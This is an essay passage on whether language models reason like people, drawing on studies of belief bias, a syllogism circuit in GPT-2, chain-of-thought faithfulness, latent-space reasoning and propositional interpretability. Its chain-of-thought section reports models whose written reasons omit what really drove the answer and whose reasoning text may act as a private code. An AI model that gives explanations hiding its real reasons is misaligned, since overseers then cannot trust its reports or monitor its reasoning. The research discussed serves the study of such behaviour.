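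The third task was Peter Wason's card puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. The puzzle becomes much easier if the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In Lampinen and colleagues' version, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a guess had a one in six chance of being right. Most people did no better than that. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better on realistic rules than on other rules, although for two models this difference was not quite significant.

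These results weaken a common argument that models do not reason because the subject of a problem affects their answers, since the same argument would imply that people do not reason either. But the results do not show that models and people reason in the same way. On the card puzzle, for instance, the models made fewer of the typical human mistakes and more of another kind. It is also unclear where the bias comes from. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy errors in what people wrote, or may learn to favour believable statements because most text is believable.

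Later models show the same pattern. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) found that larger models overcame some human biases and easily beat people on certain syllogisms, but shared many other human fallacies. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant bias towards believable conclusions in most of the models it examined.

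Churchland's account predicts such effects, because a network's knowledge of the world and its skill at inference are in the same weights. A defender of the language of thought can also explain them by adding a second process that checks conclusions against beliefs. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the effects come from one mixed process or two competing ones.

### A circuit for syllogisms

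Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019 with 345 million weights. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C, the correct continuation, and for B. They then replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the argument, and restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the preference for C.

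In the process they found, early attention heads detect that the text is repeating "all A are" and push the model towards B, the wrong answer, because B followed those words the first time. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises. A head in a middle layer then writes a signal against B into the vector for C, and later heads carry information from there to the end of the text, where C becomes more likely than B.

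A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that together perform a task. Kim and colleagues tested theirs by replacing the output of chosen heads with an average, which removed information about the particular argument. Performance fell when they did this to the circuit's heads, but performance on the letter arguments stayed intact when they did it to all the other heads. The circuit also worked when they used numbers instead of letters, or "each" instead of "all".

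With real words, the result depended on whether the premises were true. For "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", the circuit alone recovered much of the model's performance. For "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient. Millière and Buckner say world knowledge can override the circuit. Kim and colleagues' term, "contamination", fits the evidence better, because the circuit is still necessary when world knowledge interferes.

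A further test supports this. It changed the first term of such an argument, which should not affect the choice between the other two. The change made almost no difference on average when the terms were letters, but it considerably reduced the correct answer's lead when they were words. The size of this reduction varied widely between arguments.

Other small models had similar or related mechanisms. The table shows how often they completed the arguments correctly.

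| Model | Letters | Words, true premises | Words, false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The Llama and Qwen models did worse with false premises than with true ones, as one would expect from belief bias. The two Pythia models did better with false premises, so the interference is not always a simple preference for what is true.

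The circuit handles arguments whatever letters they contain, so it is a good example of Shea's general kind of computation, but it may not follow a logical rule. A procedure that discards the repeated term and keeps the other would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, and that conclusion does not follow (cats and dogs are all animals, but cats are not dogs). Kim and colleagues tested only valid arguments, so their results do not rule out such a shortcut. GPT-2 Medium also reached 60% accuracy on only four of fifteen valid forms, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four.

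For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, much depends on whether one describes the interfering heads, which bring in knowledge about pilots, as a separate system or as part of the same process. If they are separate, the model could have a sound rule and still make performance errors; otherwise, the rule was only a rule of thumb. Churchland could easily accept the second description, since he did not expect a network to contain a pure logic module.

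### What a correct proof can show

Evidence from GPT-2 is a weak basis for judging what language models can do now. Millière and Buckner report that the best models are increasingly good at advanced competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. By late 2026, AI systems had also solved long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Programs such as Lean, which check every step of a proof mechanically, had confirmed some of these results.

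No model could have copied the proofs of open problems, because they did not yet exist. Each step of a long proof must also fit the ones before it, so a model would not get far by repeating familiar phrases like "Curiosity killed the cat". These proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI systems have general procedures for handling structure, at least in mathematics. They also show that a system made of vectors can be precise enough for rigorous work.

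But a proof checker such as Lean examines only the finished proof. It would accept a correct proof whether the author found it by insight, by trying millions of variations, or by mixing sound and unsound steps and later deleting the unsound ones. A correct proof therefore cannot show whether the model's internal steps were bare inferential transitions, let alone whether the model took its premises to support its conclusions.

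It also does not show that transforming vectors was enough. A language model working on a hard proof usually writes a lot of text and reads it back, and that text contains sentences and formulas with the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought reasoning needed.

### Do the sentences do the reasoning?

Chain of thought is the hardest case for Churchland's account, because the process that leads to the answer includes written language. Developers now train their best models to write out reasoning steps before they answer, often by rewarding chains that lead to correct results, and the models do better on difficult problems as a result.

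At least part of the improvement has a mathematical explanation. A single run of a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take. For example, a text might describe a ball under one of five cups, followed by a thousand swaps of two cups each. Working out where the ball is after a swap requires knowing where it was before. A model that has to answer at once may not have enough layers to follow all the swaps. If it writes down the ball's position after each one, it only has to work out one swap at a time. Millière and Buckner cite proofs that writing intermediate steps lets transformers solve problems of this sort that no single run can solve.

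In the cup example, the sentences clearly matter. If someone changed "third cup" to "fourth cup" halfway through, a model that relied on its notes would give a different answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cutting a model's chain of thought short or inserting a mistake to see whether the answer changed. On some tasks, the model relied heavily on what it had written, and on others it usually gave the same answer despite the changes.

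A chain of thought can also give a false explanation of a model's answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues that found this. In one experiment, the prompt contained several solved multiple-choice questions, and the right answer was always the first option. This made the models more likely to choose the first option on the next question, but their written reasons hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

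Other results suggest that the words in a model's chain of reasoning may not need to make sense. Millière and Buckner report evidence that whether a chain is logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better after training on invalid or meaningless chains. They contrast this with a person writing a proof on a scratchpad, who uses each step to reach the next.

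The text can affect a model's answer without giving the model's real reasons. A meaningless string might help by giving the network more runs in which to compute, or because the model uses the string as a private code. In both cases, a reader learns nothing about the reasoning from the string. Sometimes the answer is already fixed before the model writes a valid argument for it, and the argument has no effect on the answer.

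A model's reasoning sometimes depends on both its vectors and the sentences it writes. The model can get from one sentence in a chain of reasoning to the next only by transforming vectors, and this point favours Churchland. But when a problem needs more steps than the network has layers, the text holds results that the model needs later. In the cup example, a complete explanation of the final answer would have to mention the sentence about the third cup, just as an explanation of how someone did a long multiplication has to mention the figures on the paper.

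Churchland could accept this for human beings, since he thought language came late and helps brains regulate thinking they could already do. A language model, however, did not see or move before it learned language, and its maps came from text. It learns to write a chain of thought late in training, after it has learned to predict text, so thinking in writing is an addition of a sort, but to a system that already handles language.

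### Models that reason without writing words

If the sentences only store results, a model might store those results better as vectors. Some models already generate intermediate steps without including them in their output. Chalmers mentions one, Quiet-STaR, whose steps resemble a person's inner speech and are still made of words.

Shibo Hao and colleagues went further in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), a paper from Meta. Their method, Coconut, takes the vector that the model would normally convert into a word and feeds it directly back as the next input. After several rounds, the model returns to ordinary text and gives its answer.

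An invented example shows what a model could gain. Suppose that two numbers represent its support for hypotheses A and B, and that after one step they are (0.6, 0.4). If the model has to write down a single word, it writes "A", and its next input is the embedding of that word, say (1, 0). If later evidence then adds (0, 0.3), the total is (1, 0.3), and the model stays with A. If it passes on the original vector, the total is (0.6, 0.7), and it switches to B. A word records the winner, while the vector also records how close the contest was. (A standard transformer can recover part of this information through attention to earlier vectors.)

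Hao and colleagues found that Coconut did better than written chains on a logic task that required exploring several paths, but worse on mathematical word problems. They argued that its vectors could represent several possible next steps at once. They first trained the model on written chains, then replaced the written steps with vectors a few at a time, and it did much worse without these stages. People similarly learn to add aloud before they add in their heads.

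In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues built the loop into the network itself. Their 3.5-billion-weight model runs the same group of layers repeatedly before it produces each word, and more repetitions improve its results on reasoning problems. It does not need special training on written chains of reasoning.

Both designs bring back the recurrent connections that Churchland thought were essential to a train of thought, and pass whole activation vectors from one step to the next. They support his view that reasoning in several steps doesn't have to go through sentences. They do not refute the language of thought, because the vectors in the loop may still have parts that stand for names, properties and their pairings. To find out, researchers would have to examine those vectors with the methods that revealed binding tags.

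### Reading propositions in vectors

Researchers who study a model's vectors often want to state their findings in sentences. Chalmers calls this propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or having the goal of winning a game. He thinks a list of active concepts is not enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even someone who knew the whole proposition would not yet know whether the model believes it, wants it or is merely supposing it.

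Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain its goal of winning, then the 0.8 probability it assigns to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and then its new goal of making that move. He expects a neural network's current judgments to be in its activations and its standing beliefs to be in its weights. Churchland drew a similar distinction between a network's representation of the present situation and its general knowledge.

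Researchers can already do small parts of this. In a 2022 study that Chalmers discusses, Kevin Meng and colleagues found a middle layer that was especially important when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they altered the model at that layer, it completed the sentence with "Rome" instead. The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, much as a person who believed the tower was there would. But when the text began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

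Later work by Feng and colleagues used binding to read whole propositions from activations. One probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country, so together they can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The method works only for kinds of facts the researchers have prepared for. It also reads only what a model treats as true in a described situation, so it would not find the model's goals. Chalmers expects the full project to take decades.

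He partly accepts the objection that propositional attitudes are the wrong framework for AI. He credits Patricia and Paul Churchland with stressing that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and expects researchers to refine or replace them. But he thinks some kind of attitude with content will remain, because it is hard to explain people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world. A description of the arithmetic might predict everything a model does without identifying its reasons.

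Chalmers's "generalized propositional attitudes" do not require sentences in the head. A mouse's map of its surroundings counts as one because the map can be accurate or inaccurate. A thermostat has them too, because it represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. Under this broad definition, Churchland's maps are also generalized propositional attitudes, so his theory would explain such attitudes instead of eliminating them.

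However, this lets folk psychology survive rather easily. Churchland doubted that beliefs are separate inner states that each cause behaviour, not that a system can respond to its surroundings, as a thermostat responds to temperature. Describing a state in a sentence does not show that it is such a belief, just as describing a table's length with a number does not show that the table contains numbers.

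Evidence against Churchland would have to come from interventions. If researchers could change a single belief and the model then drew the appropriate conclusions in every context, folk psychology would have identified a real part of how the model works. The Eiffel Tower experiment partly meets this test, because one change affected both a direct answer and travel advice. But the change failed when the question was reversed, which favours Churchland. A person who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome also believes that Rome has the Eiffel Tower, and folk psychology has no name for a state that supports only the first belief.
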